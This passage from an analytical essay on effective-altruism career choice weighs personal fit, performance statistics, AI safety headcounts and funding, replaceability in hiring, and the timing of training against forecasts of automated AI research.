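| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Work done by cooks and similar staff | 3.7% | 1.7 |
| Work done by mail carriers and similar staff | 3.0% | 1.4 |

If the top 1% of scientists receive 7.2% of the citations, they average 7.2 times as many as the mean scientist, so their personal fit is 7.2, to the extent that citations measure what matters. By the same reasoning, the top 1% of Y Combinator founders have a personal fit of more than 80.

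The conversion also shows a mistake in the last two rows. If the top 1% of cooks had a 3.7% share, they would average 3.7 times the mean, yet Daniel and Todd put the best cook in 10,000 at only 2.2 times the median. The normal distribution they used for these jobs implies shares of about 1.9% for cooks and 1.5% for mail carriers, about half the published figures. Ordinary jobs therefore differ from science more than the review suggests. Performance varies more in jobs such as medicine and law than in cooking, with a standard deviation of about 48% of the mean against 32%, but this is still small compared with the variation among authors or founders.

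Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, attribute the very unequal output in some fields to small early advantages that compound. In American football, for example, a receiver who catches well gets more passes, and so makes more catches, even if he never improves. They used 229 datasets with 633,876 observations of about 625,000 people, including researchers, entertainers, politicians, athletes and salespeople. They found that stars were more common where past success makes further output easier, where a few people can dominate and where workers have more autonomy. Stars were rarer where something limits how much one person can produce. A doctor can see only so many patients in a day, whereas any number of companies can use the same AI safety technique, so fit probably varies more in safety research than in clinical work.

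Aguinis and colleagues described the top of each distribution with a power law, in which the proportion of people producing more than x falls as x^−(α − 1). A smaller α means more extreme top performers. The average α was 3.35. At that value, one in five people above the point where the power law starts produces at least twice the starting level, and about one in 220 produces at least ten times that level.

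Other psychologists dispute this picture. Beck, Beatty and Sackett argued in 2014 that large departures from a normal distribution are often an artefact of how researchers measure performance. For example, points scored per minute on court by professional basketball players have no heavy tail. Yet in the data that Aguinis and colleagues collected on the same league, the median player scored 665 career points and the highest scorer 38,387, or 58 times as many. Both results can be right, because coaches give better players more minutes and longer careers. Which one matters for choosing a career depends on whether posts are scarce. If they are, points per minute are the better guide to what a person adds, because one player's time on court reduces the time available to others.

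Daniel and Todd distrust the statistics on both sides. Beck's team compared the normal distribution only with an exponential one, which isn't heavy-tailed either. Aguinis's team fitted only power laws, although some of their graphs look log-normal, the pattern that often results from multiplying many independent factors. Dozens of their datasets also have an α of exactly 3.50, which looks like the upper limit of the software's search rather than a measurement. If so, the true tails are thinner than the fits imply. Small choices in fitting also change the results a lot. When a blogger fitted the bestseller data with two standard programs, one fit implied that the top 1% of authors account for 71% of the weeks on the list, and the other implied 46%.

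Multiplying factors together doesn't guarantee large differences either. A commenter on the review simulated a job in which performance is the product of two abilities, each distributed like IQ scores, and found that the top 1% produced only 1.6% of the output. The exact curve doesn't matter for most people choosing a career, because power laws and log-normal distributions that fit the same data differ mainly for people rarer than one in several thousand.

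### How much of the difference anyone can predict

People can use fit to choose a career only if they know about it beforehand, and large differences in results don't show that they can. A lottery produces enormous differences between people who had identical prospects when they bought their tickets. Daniel and Todd report that the top 1% of successful bestselling authors stay on the list more than 25 times as long as the median author in the group. One reader replied that such an author probably has only a little more talent and a slightly better marketing team, in a market where winners take most of the sales. Another reader argued that the best researcher in science may get most of the citations even if the next best would have produced work of nearly the same quality, so citations can exaggerate how much the good done depends on who does the work.

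Suppose that performance is ability multiplied by luck, and that luck is independent of ability and nobody can foresee it. A person's expected performance is then

expected performance = ability × average luck

Since average luck is the same for everyone, predictions vary only as much as ability does, however wildly the results vary afterwards.

The clearest evidence comes from a 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues, which Daniel and Todd describe in detail. It followed 2,887 physicists with long careers and treated the citations to each paper as the product of the scientist's ability, which stays fixed, and luck, which varies randomly from paper to paper. At the 99th percentile, luck was 9.4 times its median and ability 2.9 times. Luck matters more than ability for a single paper's citations but averages out over a career, so differences in lifetime citations come mainly from ability. Estimates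 of ability from a scientist's early papers predicted Nobel prizes better than total citations did, but they were still unreliable. Among scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, predictions of a standard citation index based on their first 20 papers were off by more than two standard deviations about 40% of the time. The estimates also come too late to help with a career choice, because the study counted citations ten years after publication, so an estimate based on six years of work takes sixteen years to make.

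School competitions give earlier evidence of these differences. Agarwal and Gaulé found that each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5% more citations to a contestant's later mathematical work. The maximum score is 42, so a contestant with full marks should expect about six times the citations of one who scored nothing. That is a large difference among teenagers who were all good enough to enter.

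For most jobs, psychologists judge a predictor by its correlation with later performance, from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one. Estimates for tests of general mental ability range from 0.22 to 0.65. Two reviews that drew on broadly the same evidence reached 0.22 and 0.51. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and reliable, has a correlation of about 0.2.

Estimates of how well mental ability tests predict job performance differ so much because employers observe the performance only of people they hired. Those people have a narrower range of test scores than all applicants, which makes the test look less useful than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concludes that earlier reviews adjusted it too far. It lowers most estimates by 0.10 to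 0.20, which would reduce an estimate of 0.51 to between 0.31 and 0.41. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, ranked highest. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, describes this as a challenge to 50 years of research. A critic has called the revision premature, arguing that it rests on too many subjective decisions about when to adjust.

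### How a tenfold advantage shrinks

Suppose an applicant appears ten times as productive as the median applicant on a trial project. If trial results and later performance are both log-normal with the same spread, and their logarithms have a correlation of r, her expected productivity on the job is 10^r times that of someone with a median trial result. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for someone who appears a hundred times better suited to one job than to another, assuming the trials for both are equally informative.

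| Correlation between trial and later performance | Expected advantage if it appears tenfold | Expected advantage if it appears hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 40 |

*The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), which draws on a study at the Software Engineering Institute, attributes half the variation in the effort programmers need to write a program to differences in skill, and the other half to day-to-day variation in the same programmer. The best and worst performers usually changed from one program to the next, and most of the spread came from a few very poor performances. If the split is also even for the logarithm of effort, the logarithms for two programs by the same person have a correlation of 0.5. Someone who finishes one task ten times as fast as the median programmer, like the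 "10x" programmer managers often talk of, should then expect to be about three times as fast on the next.

A person usually knows far more about her fit for her present work than for work she has never tried, so the two estimates should move toward 1 by different amounts. The epidemiologist in the opening example had a fit of 3 for pandemic prevention and 0.3 for AI, a ratio of 10. Suppose her long record in pandemic prevention has a correlation of 0.8 with her future work there, while her guess about AI has a correlation of only 0.3 with how well she would do in that field. Her best estimates become 2.4 and 0.7, and the ratio falls to about 3.5.

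This calculation pulls both estimates towards the typical recruit. If she knows that people with her training usually struggle in AI research, she should pull the AI estimate towards their average instead, which might leave it close to the original estimate. But she shouldn't assume that they struggle without checking how they have done.

### The same person in two jobs

Most of this evidence compares different people in one job, but the break-even ratio compares the same person in two jobs, so any advantage she would have in both cancels out. The reader of Kwa's post who doubted that fit could vary a hundredfold wrote that showing one researcher is 100 times as good as another in the same field is relatively little evidence about comparative advantage.

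The figures for individual jobs still allow a rough estimate. If output has the same log-normal spread in two jobs, and people's results in them have a correlation of c on a logarithmic scale, then the standard deviation of the logarithm of the fit ratio is √(2(1 − c)) times that of the logarithm of output in either job. The table gives the ratio at the 99th percentile, for a person better suited to one of the jobs than 99 people in 100.

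| Both jobs are as unequal as | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Writing scientific papers | 6.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Earning scientific citations | 17 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Staying on the bestseller list | 100 | 26 | 7.9 |

The ratio reaches 100 only if performance in both jobs is as unequal as it is in writing bestsellers, and skill at one job is unrelated to skill at the other. A correlation of zero is unlikely for two demanding jobs, since general mental ability helps in nearly all of them. The table also describes results in hindsight. If a person can predict her performance with a correlation of only 0.5, the ratio of 100 becomes an expected 10, and the 17 for citations becomes about 4. This supports the reader's guess for people who could realistically take either job. However, Daniel and Todd didn't measure how performance in one job relates to performance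 in another, so all three values of c are assumptions.

Much larger ratios occur when someone is close to useless in one of the jobs. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* describes "o-ring production", in which a person must get every step right. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a research project has ten steps, someone with a 90% chance of completing each step finishes 35% of such projects. Someone with a 60% chance doesn't look hopeless at any particular step, but finishes only 0.6% of the projects, which is 58 times fewer.

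Daniel and Todd also ask whether people in early-stage fields without established methods, perhaps including parts of AI safety, need to exceed some threshold before they have any impact. If they do, someone below it has a fit of zero, and no break-even ratio is high enough to justify hiring her. A poor fit is also worse than these data suggest, because a badly judged AI project can do harm, and measures such as papers and sales can't go below zero. Training can lift some people over the threshold, so a ratio of 100 today may not last.

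For someone competent at two jobs, being better suited to one usually makes less difference than enthusiasts suggest. In the citation data that Daniel and Todd collected, the scientist at the 90th percentile has 1.5 times as many citations as the one at the 80th, and the scientist at the 95th has about twice as many as the one at the 80th. 80,000 Hours suggests a larger difference, saying that the same rise in a field such as research could make a person's expected output several times higher. A gain of 1.5 to 2 times could justify changing jobs if the problems were equally important. It wouldn't justify moving from AI to pandemic prevention even at a break-even ratio of 3, the lowest that published risk estimates suggest if the fields are equally tractable and crowded.

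### Advice to put fit first

Several people who give advice on AI careers nevertheless treat fit as one of the most important factors. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that the difference between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of jobs in the field. He is comparing research with engineering, operations or politics, all aimed at the same risk. The scale of the problem is therefore the same for each job, and the other differences between jobs may well be smaller than a threefold or fivefold difference in fit. His advice doesn't carry over to a choice between working on AI and working on malaria, because he assumes that AI safety is the most effective place to work.

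Holden Karnofsky, who developed the original three-factor framework, thinks it is bad for people to rush into AI jobs that suit them only moderately. If necessary, he would rather they stayed out of the field while building skills and waiting for a great fit. He expects the number of useful jobs to grow. He also warns that most of them require more than taking instructions and applying a narrow skill, and that somebody will consider almost any work in the field useless or harmful. Both difficulties make a poor fit a bigger problem. How long people can wait depends on how quickly AI advances.

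In his broader advice, Karnofsky recommends building aptitudes, such as running organisations or doing research, that people might become outstanding at and could later use on many problems. A graduate who is good at managing people can therefore learn to do it well at a climate charity before deciding whether AI is 3 or 300 times as important as climate change. The approach loses its appeal if the skill doesn't transfer, or if she grows so attached to the first cause that she never reconsiders.

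An anonymous adviser told 80,000 Hours that they would probably rather be world-class at a job that may not matter much in itself than be an "okay" AI safety researcher. People at the top of a field meet other outstanding people and receive offers that a middling researcher never gets, including from AI companies and governments. Much of the value of this choice therefore comes from what a successful person can do about AI later.

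The adviser also says that people underestimate how hard this is. Reaching that level might take 30 to 80 good hours a week, for 45 to 50 weeks a year, over at least five years and often 10 to 20. That is 6,750 to 80,000 hours, and most people who put in the time still won't be among the best in the world. If reaching the top elsewhere would eventually do 20 times as much good as an okay career in AI safety, and falling short would do none, she would need at least a 5% chance of success for that path to match the okay career. If her chance were 1%, the okay career would do five times as much good in expectation. The adviser has seen people get "incredible opportunities" in AI because they reached the top of something, but those are only the people who succeeded. The many who fell short don't get these opportunities and are easy to overlook.

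### Calling an existing interest "fit"

People can also use fit to justify what they already wanted to do. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* (Joris, 2024) describes an event for newcomers to effective altruism, where many attendees planned to keep working on climate change or gender equality. Because they had studied the subject and felt motivated by it, they concluded that their fit was excellent and therefore that this work was the best thing they could do. Joris suspects that many of them overestimated their fit, underestimated how much causes differ, or cared about a particular cause more than about doing the most good. He recommends looking for high-impact options first and only then considering which might be a good fit.

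One commenter explained why fit is so open to this. It is imprecise and depends on many things that are hard to observe, and each person can claim to know her own abilities best. She can therefore raise the estimate for the job she wants and lower it for the job she doesn't. If she overestimates her fit for the familiar work by a factor of two and underestimates her fit for the alternative by the same factor, the ratio between them is four times too high. That factor of four is larger than six of the twelve ratios estimated in the table above.

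Others defended the newcomers. One argued that motivation and existing knowledge are part of fit, and that a climate campaigner who feels no excitement about AI would have to compete with people who already have expertise and find it easy to work hard. Another thought that a graduate with quantitative skills might do little more at GiveWell than the next person it could have hired, but might transform a charity that works on gender equality. That is a good reason to choose the smaller cause if she has looked at both jobs and found it to be true, but she can't infer it from having enjoyed her degree. A staff member at 80,000 Hours similarly said that caring about an issue improves a person's fit for working on it, but that it is far too quick to conclude from this that it is where she fits best.

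A third commenter observed that people who study the inner workings of AI models because they already enjoyed it rarely get this warning. The same bias can affect them. A programmer who finds AI fascinating has as much reason to check her fit as someone who has always cared about the climate, and because AI is popular among her friends, she is less likely to be asked to.

If interest grows once a person starts a job, a lack of enthusiasm beforehand shouldn't count for much. The evidence comes from people's experience and is mixed. Ngo thinks it is fairly rare to be good at something and not enjoy it, because being good at it is often enjoyable in itself. He suggests that someone in that position continue until even a string of successes fails to excite her. But one adviser whom 80,000 Hours interviewed began their career with work that others said needed doing, and found it "incredibly draining".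 This adviser thinks people can judge from outside which job would be most effective, but have to do the job to learn whether they enjoy it.

Trying a job tests ability as well as interest. Ngo recommends hands-on projects with quick feedback over further reading, and warns that people who are excellent at something seldom feel excellent, because they judge what is normal by their own ability. An epidemiologist who finds pandemic work easy may underrate her fit for it, though colleagues she sees struggling could tell her otherwise. The adviser who found early work draining would give a new job about six months, so that the employer gets something back for the training, and would expect anyone still unhappy after a year to move on. This adviser thinks it would be a tragedy to spend 20 or 30 years in the wrong job, but not a year or two.

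## Hiring surveys and headcounts: how much one more worker adds

Someone who would be better at a smaller problem than at AI also needs to know how many people already work on each. In 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks*, Benjamin Todd estimated in April 2025 that fewer than 10,000 people were working full-time on reducing the risks from AI. He also gave the number as "a few thousand", and compared it with the millions who work on established issues such as cancer and climate change.

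The most detailed count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations by name and estimates how many full-time staff each has. Its totals for September 2025 are about 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the whole field grew by about 40% a year and non-technical work by about 70%. A curve fitted to staff numbers at the technical organisations gives slower growth of 21% a year. The starting point is also uncertain, since 80,000 Hours' estimate for January 2023 was 400 people, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 200 and 1,000.

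The 2025 list leaves some people out and wrongly counts others. A reader who does technical safety research at a university objected that it misses people doing the same work outside self-described AI safety organisations. It counts only 90 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Olson's rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) is that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which could mean several times 90. But someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks, and the technical list includes Apart Research twice. The omissions are probably larger, so 1,100 looks low and Todd's few thousand is believable.

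The workforce is also spread very unevenly across problems. In a 2026 SuperDataScience interview, *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, Todd suggested that about 1,000 people work on alignment and perhaps 20 on the danger of AI concentrating extreme power in a few hands. Someone who chooses to work on AI can therefore still enter a field with very few people in it.

### Spending on AI and on other problems

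Funding has grown faster than the workforce. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of grant-makers, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some money counted twice where one funder gives through another. Most of the funding comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals exclude what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

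If money triples in a year while the workforce grows by 40%, funding per worker more than doubles. This weakens the case for earning to give to AI safety and strengthens the case for working in it, at least for people organisations can use. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can do.

Its biosecurity grants have risen just as quickly from a lower base: $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, favours AI more heavily. Of the roughly $34 million it gave in 2025, 86% went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

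Work on farmed animals has far less money but a similar number of people. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* found that 211 organisations spent $259.6 million a year, about 30% more than in 2021. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving's farm animal newsletter estimated that the movement had a few thousand full-time advocates. In global health, Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes that GiveWell recommends, but it is only one donor, and most of the field's funding comes from governments.

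### The best division of workers

Under logarithmic returns, one more typical worker adds about

1.44 × scale × tractability ÷ workers already there

Imagine dividing a fixed number of people between AI and pandemics. As long as this figure is higher for AI, moving someone from pandemics to AI does more good. Each move lowers the figure for AI and raises the one for pandemics, until they are equal and further moves gain nothing. At that point

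AI workers ÷ pandemic workers = (scale × tractability of AI) ÷ (scale × tractability of pandemics)

An extra worker now adds the same in both fields, however much larger AI risk is, because the crowding in AI exactly offsets its size. The break-even ratio is 1, so everyone should go where their fit is better. For any other division,

break-even ratio = best ratio of workers ÷ actual ratio of workers

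The epidemiologist's break-even ratio of 20 came from an invented example in which AI's scale × tractability was ten times that of pandemics, but AI had half as many workers. The break-even ratio is the best ratio of AI to pandemic workers, 10, divided by the actual ratio, 0.5. If the AI workforce grew by 40% a year from 1,000 while the pandemic workforce stayed at 2,000, the break-even ratio would halve about every two years and fall to 1 after about nine years.

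So the general case for choosing to work on AI risk requires both that the risk is large and that the field has fewer workers than the problem's scale and tractability justify.

### Whether AI is understaffed

The table compares AI's resources with those of two other problems. AI is understaffed relative to a problem if AI's scale × tractability, divided by that problem's, is greater than the ratio in the last column.

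| Compared with | Measure | AI's resources ÷ the other problem's |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | AI philanthropy in 2026 against 80,000 Hours' figure of $1–2 billion | 0.9–1.8 |
| Engineered pandemics | Coefficient Giving's grants in 2026 | About 7 |
| Farmed animals | Philanthropy for AI in 2026 against farmed animal spending in 2024 | 7 |
| Farmed animals | Full-time workers | About 1, or less |

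Published estimates put AI risk at 3 to 40 times the risk from engineered pandemics. If the two problems are equally tractable, the first row gives a break-even ratio of 1.7 to 44, so AI is understaffed throughout the range. The second row gives 0.4 to 6. At the lower end of that range, pandemic prevention needs people instead, as Ajeya Cotra suggested when she advised many generalists to switch to it.

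The wider measure is better in principle, because existing work on pandemics reduces the need for another worker, whoever paid for it. But the AI side of that comparison leaves out governments and companies, and adding them would raise the ratio, perhaps a good deal. The epidemiologist's fit ratio came to about 3.5 after allowing for her uncertainty. With either measure, she should stay in pandemic prevention if AI risk is 3 times as large and move if it is 40 times as large. Between those values, better headcounts could change her decision.

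For nuclear war, the rule gives a funding threshold below which the field would be more underfunded than AI. On Ord's estimates, AI is 100 times the risk, so with $1.8 billion going to AI, the threshold is $18 million a year. On the superforecasters' ratio of 5, it is $360 million. The nuclear field recently lost the donor behind 45% of its philanthropic funding and might well fall below the second figure, so a nuclear specialist has good reason to look up the field's budget before leaving it.

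AI risk has the clearest advantage over causes that many people already work on. If a million people work on cancer and 5,000 on AI risk, cancer's scale multiplied by its tractability would have to be 200 times that of AI risk for one more worker to add as much. The multiple is smaller for a narrow part of global health, such as distributing bed nets, because far fewer people work on it.

Siméon Campos, an AI safety advocate, argued in 2022 that about 95% of longtermists should work on AI. He assumed instead that returns would be roughly linear for the first few thousand people, with each recruit adding about as much as the one before. Even if he was right, Todd's figure suggests that the field has now reached about that size.

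### Why people who rank AI first still spread resources

In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders from effective altruism's community-building organisations. On average, they thought 26.8% of the movement's money over the next five years should go to AI, 15.7% to global health, 14.7% to farmed animals, 10.2% to building the community and 8.2% to biosecurity. Answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%.

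A cause can rank first and still receive less than half of the resources. If AI's scale × tractability were three times that of each of eight other causes, the allocation rule would give AI 3 parts in 11, or 27%. The leaders' average for AI is 3.3 times their average for biosecurity, close to Ord's ratio between the two risks.

Diminishing returns can't explain the whole spread, though. They depend on what everyone spends, and governments already spend far more on global health than effective altruists ever will. The leaders' medians in 2018 implied that a dollar did 33 times as much good when spent on the long-term future as on global health. A donor who believed that should keep giving to the long-term future until its returns had fallen 33-fold. Respondents who gave 15% to global health presumably had other reasons, such as doubt about their own moral views or about how much money AI organisations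 could use well.

Todd gives another reason in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A community of people who want to do good in general can change causes if a different problem becomes more pressing, which a community built around AI can't easily do. That was partly why he kept building effective altruism after AI had started to look urgent. As he came to expect powerful AI sooner, he found the case for working on it directly stronger, and he switched to doing that.

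Spending has become more concentrated on AI than the leaders recommended. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants for AI are about seven times its grants for biosecurity and nearly six times what it has set aside for GiveWell's recommendations. The leaders' averages imply ratios of 3.3 and 1.7. The comparison is loose, because Coefficient Giving also funds other work on global health and expectations about AI have shifted since 2024. But anyone who still accepts the 2024 averages has reason to suspect that the next dollar does more good outside AI. This might not apply to the next worker, since this part of the survey asked only about money.

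Rethink Priorities itself urges caution. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, some said their answers might change with more thought, and the organisers had invited people partly for their knowledge of fundraising and branding.

### When a runner-up would take the job

Even in an understaffed field, someone who takes a job adds less than its full value if another person would have taken it. Rethink Priorities asked the leaders how much money would compensate their organisation for hiring its second choice instead of its first, and how much for leaving the post empty. It also asked how much the whole community would need to make up for not gaining a new member with the same lifetime potential as a typical hire. The table gives the averages.

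| | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Post filled instead of empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| One more such person in the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

On these averages, hiring the first choice rather than the runner-up adds about a third of the post's value. The median ratios imply a smaller share, about a fifth for junior posts and a quarter for senior ones. All the figures are uncertain, because answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, a few high answers pulled up the averages, and respondents complained that the questions were hard to understand.

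What happens to the runner-up matters as much as the gap between the candidates:

what she adds = her work in the job − the runner-up's work in the job + what the runner-up does instead

If the runner-up for a junior post goes back to a commercial job that does no particular good, hiring the first choice adds about $89,000. If the runner-up instead takes an equally useful post that would otherwise have stayed empty, they add back the $183,000 of value lost to the first organisation. The total is then $272,000, the same as if the first choice had filled an empty post. Recruiters can make this more likely by referring second-place candidates to other organisations, as 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* recommends.

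Rethink Priorities notes that the median value of a second-choice junior candidate, $95,000, may be roughly what it costs to employ one, so an organisation that loses its first choice might sensibly hire nobody.

Replaceability affects a choice between causes only if it differs between them. If the epidemiologist would add a third of her work's value in both AI and pandemics, replaceability wouldn't affect her choice. If she would be irreplaceable in pandemics but add only a third of her work's value in AI, her break-even ratio would fall from 20 to 6.7. If she would add only a fifth in AI, it would fall to 4, slightly above her fit ratio of 3.5.

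The leaders may also overrate their first choices. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, the hiring tests have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, and performance varies as much as it does in medicine and law. The employer should expect the top-ranked applicant to outperform the second by only about 5%. With five serious candidates, the expected gap is about 10%. A gap of a fifth to a third is plausible only if performance varies much more in these jobs than in medicine and law, or if the tests are unusually good.

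### How many people are turned away

Fellowships, which pay or support newcomers to do a few months of research under a mentor, give the best public evidence about runners-up. At MATS, one of the best-known, the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* (2025). MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 189 of them as people they might take. Of those, 126 received offers and half as many, 63, went on a waiting list. The last person to get a place probably added little more than the first person on the waiting list would have, though a much stronger fellow could have added a lot.

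Pivotal (2026), a nine-week programme in London, accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. The part-time programme SPAR accepted about 18% for one recent cohort, according to yeedrag's *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch, the organisers found a misunderstanding about the selection process, and yeedrag got a place. Selection this noisy rejects some people who are as good as those it accepts.

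Applicants also lose time when acceptance rates are low. yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS. In the discussion of Nick (2026) in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, one commenter argued that if only a tenth as many people applied for these positions, the best of them would not be noticeably worse. Under the assumptions used above for 300 applicants, the best of 30 would be about 10% less productive than the best of 300. That loss might be worth accepting when hiring for a junior post, since it would spare 270 people the application, but less so when hiring someone to run an organisation.

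### Whether poor fit with AI work is rare

Campos expects few longtermists to be badly suited to AI work, because AI safety and governance need people with a wide range of skills. His examples include project managers, executive assistants, designers, novelists, psychologists, people who build political influence and people who earn a lot of money. He thinks even most longtermists with a biology background should work on AI.

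Hiring surveys support his point about the range of skills. Leaders at the 2024 forum rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy scored highest, averaging 6.8, and management, media experience and government expertise also scored well. Many technical skills scored lower, and philosophical training got 3.0. These ratings were for effective altruism as a whole, but Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, found a similar pattern in AI safety. The people hardest to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Respondents thought that one to three years of policy experience was enough to be useful.

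By 2026 the shortage of managers had become more pressing because organisations had much more money to spend. 80,000 Hours reports that in two surveys, AI safety organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people wanted the job. Todd also lists communications as a shortage.

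Yet people with these skills often can't get hired. Nick describes jobs that attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and asks how a field with so many candidates can be short of people. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that many applicants lack the skills or field knowledge a job requires, and that organisations may not have the managers to take on more staff. John Teichman of MATS reached a similar conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors, so organisations select people who need little supervision and rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust.

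Nick was not satisfied, and pointed out that during the pandemic, technology companies that urgently needed staff hired people who weren't a perfect match and trained them. If AI organisations lack managers, he argued, they should spend their money on training some. According to 80,000 Hours, many already promote junior staff who understand the organisation's thinking instead of recruiting experienced outsiders. Another commenter thought that organisations give too much weight to a couple of years in effective altruism and too little to senior experience elsewhere. If so, many rejected applicants would do the work well, but their talent doesn't help reduce AI risk until somebody hires them.

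Campos's claim therefore holds best for people whose work is much the same in any organisation. An accountant is about as productive at an AI charity as at a malaria charity, so her fit ratio is close to 1 and even a small shortage of staff in AI should be a good enough reason for her to move. 80,000 Hours says that well-defined jobs, such as running personnel or computer systems, usually require less knowledge of AI safety. But organisations can also find replacements most easily for these jobs.

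The claim is weaker for specialists and for senior managers from outside the field. A field's need for biologists or executives doesn't show that a particular one would be as useful there as in her present job, and the break-even ratio depends on that comparison. Senior posts usually require both experience and a detailed understanding of AI risk, and few people have both. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that thirteen professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in law, policy, operations and similar work, described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change.

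The epidemiologist's estimated fit for AI work was only 0.7, and an employer who knew this would probably choose somebody else. She might still find an AI job that uses her expertise, such as testing whether AI systems could help someone make a virus. Her fit for that job could be well above 0.7, and she can apply for it before leaving her current one.

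## Forecasts of AI progress and whether to train first

The epidemiologist's estimated fit of 0.7 for AI work describes what she could do soon after switching. Five years of training might raise it to 3. But during those years other people will join the field, and companies and governments may make most of the decisions she hoped to influence. So whether she should train first depends partly on how soon those decisions will be made.

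### Todd's timing model

In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd described three scenarios for when AI will be able to do AI research by itself. He chose this milestone because each leading company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, about 1,000 times the present workforce, and fit roughly five years of progress into one.

In Todd's fastest scenario, automated research arrives within a couple of years, as staff at the leading AI companies expect. In the middle scenario, they have underestimated the bottlenecks, and it arrives in the early 2030s. In the slowest, computing power becomes too expensive to keep scaling up, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

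Some people argue that everyone should plan for the fastest scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter most. Todd replies that a student who has just started college can do very little by 2029. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who has spent ten years rising through government can help "maybe like 10 times, 100 times more" than a new graduate. This was a guess made in conversation, without data. It also compares a senior post with a junior one, so the evidence on how much people differ within the same job can't confirm it.

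Todd concludes that most people should plan for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. A person's ability to help rises over time, while the leverage and neglectedness of AI work fall. He puts the best year where the two curves cross, but strictly the crossing point has no meaning, because ability and leverage have different units. The best year is when their product peaks, which happens when a year's growth in ability just offsets the fall in leverage. If ability rises tenfold over ten years, it grows 26% a year, so another year of training is worthwhile only if leverage falls by less than 21%. A hundredfold rise over the same period is 58% a year, enough to offset a fall of 37%. Established people can't raise their ability nearly as fast, which is why Todd advises them to concentrate on the short scenarios and younger people to look further ahead.

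### Switching now or training for five years

That rule suits someone who will have only one chance to help, but most people contribute over many years. Suppose a graduate can either take a junior job in AI policy now or spend five years in a government department first. Suppose also that her work on AI counts only until AI research is automated, and that after five years in government she would get five times as much done each year as if she had spent them in the AI job. The probabilities below are invented.

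| AI research is automated | Probability | Years of work if she switches now | Equivalent years if she trains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| After 8 years | 30% | 8 | 15 |
| After 25 years | 20% | 25 | 100 |
| Expected total | | 8.4 | 24.5 |

Training comes out almost three times as good, even though it has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. But the table gives a year of work in the 2040s the same weight as a year of work now. Under logarithmic returns, one person's contribution shrinks as the field grows, and estimates of AI safety's recent growth range from 21% to 40% a year. At 21%, each year's work is worth 83% as much as the previous year's, and the totals become 3.4 for switching now and 3.6 for training, which is nearly a tie. At 40%, they become 2.5 and 1.3, so she should switch now.

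The next table shows how many times more productive the training must make her to break even. The columns vary the chance of automation within two years. The other two scenarios have probabilities of 40% each in the first column, 30% and 20% in the second, and 15% and 5% in the third.

| Growth of the field | 20% chance within two years | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
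| 21% a year | 3.5 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 40% a year | 7.2 | 10 | 22 |

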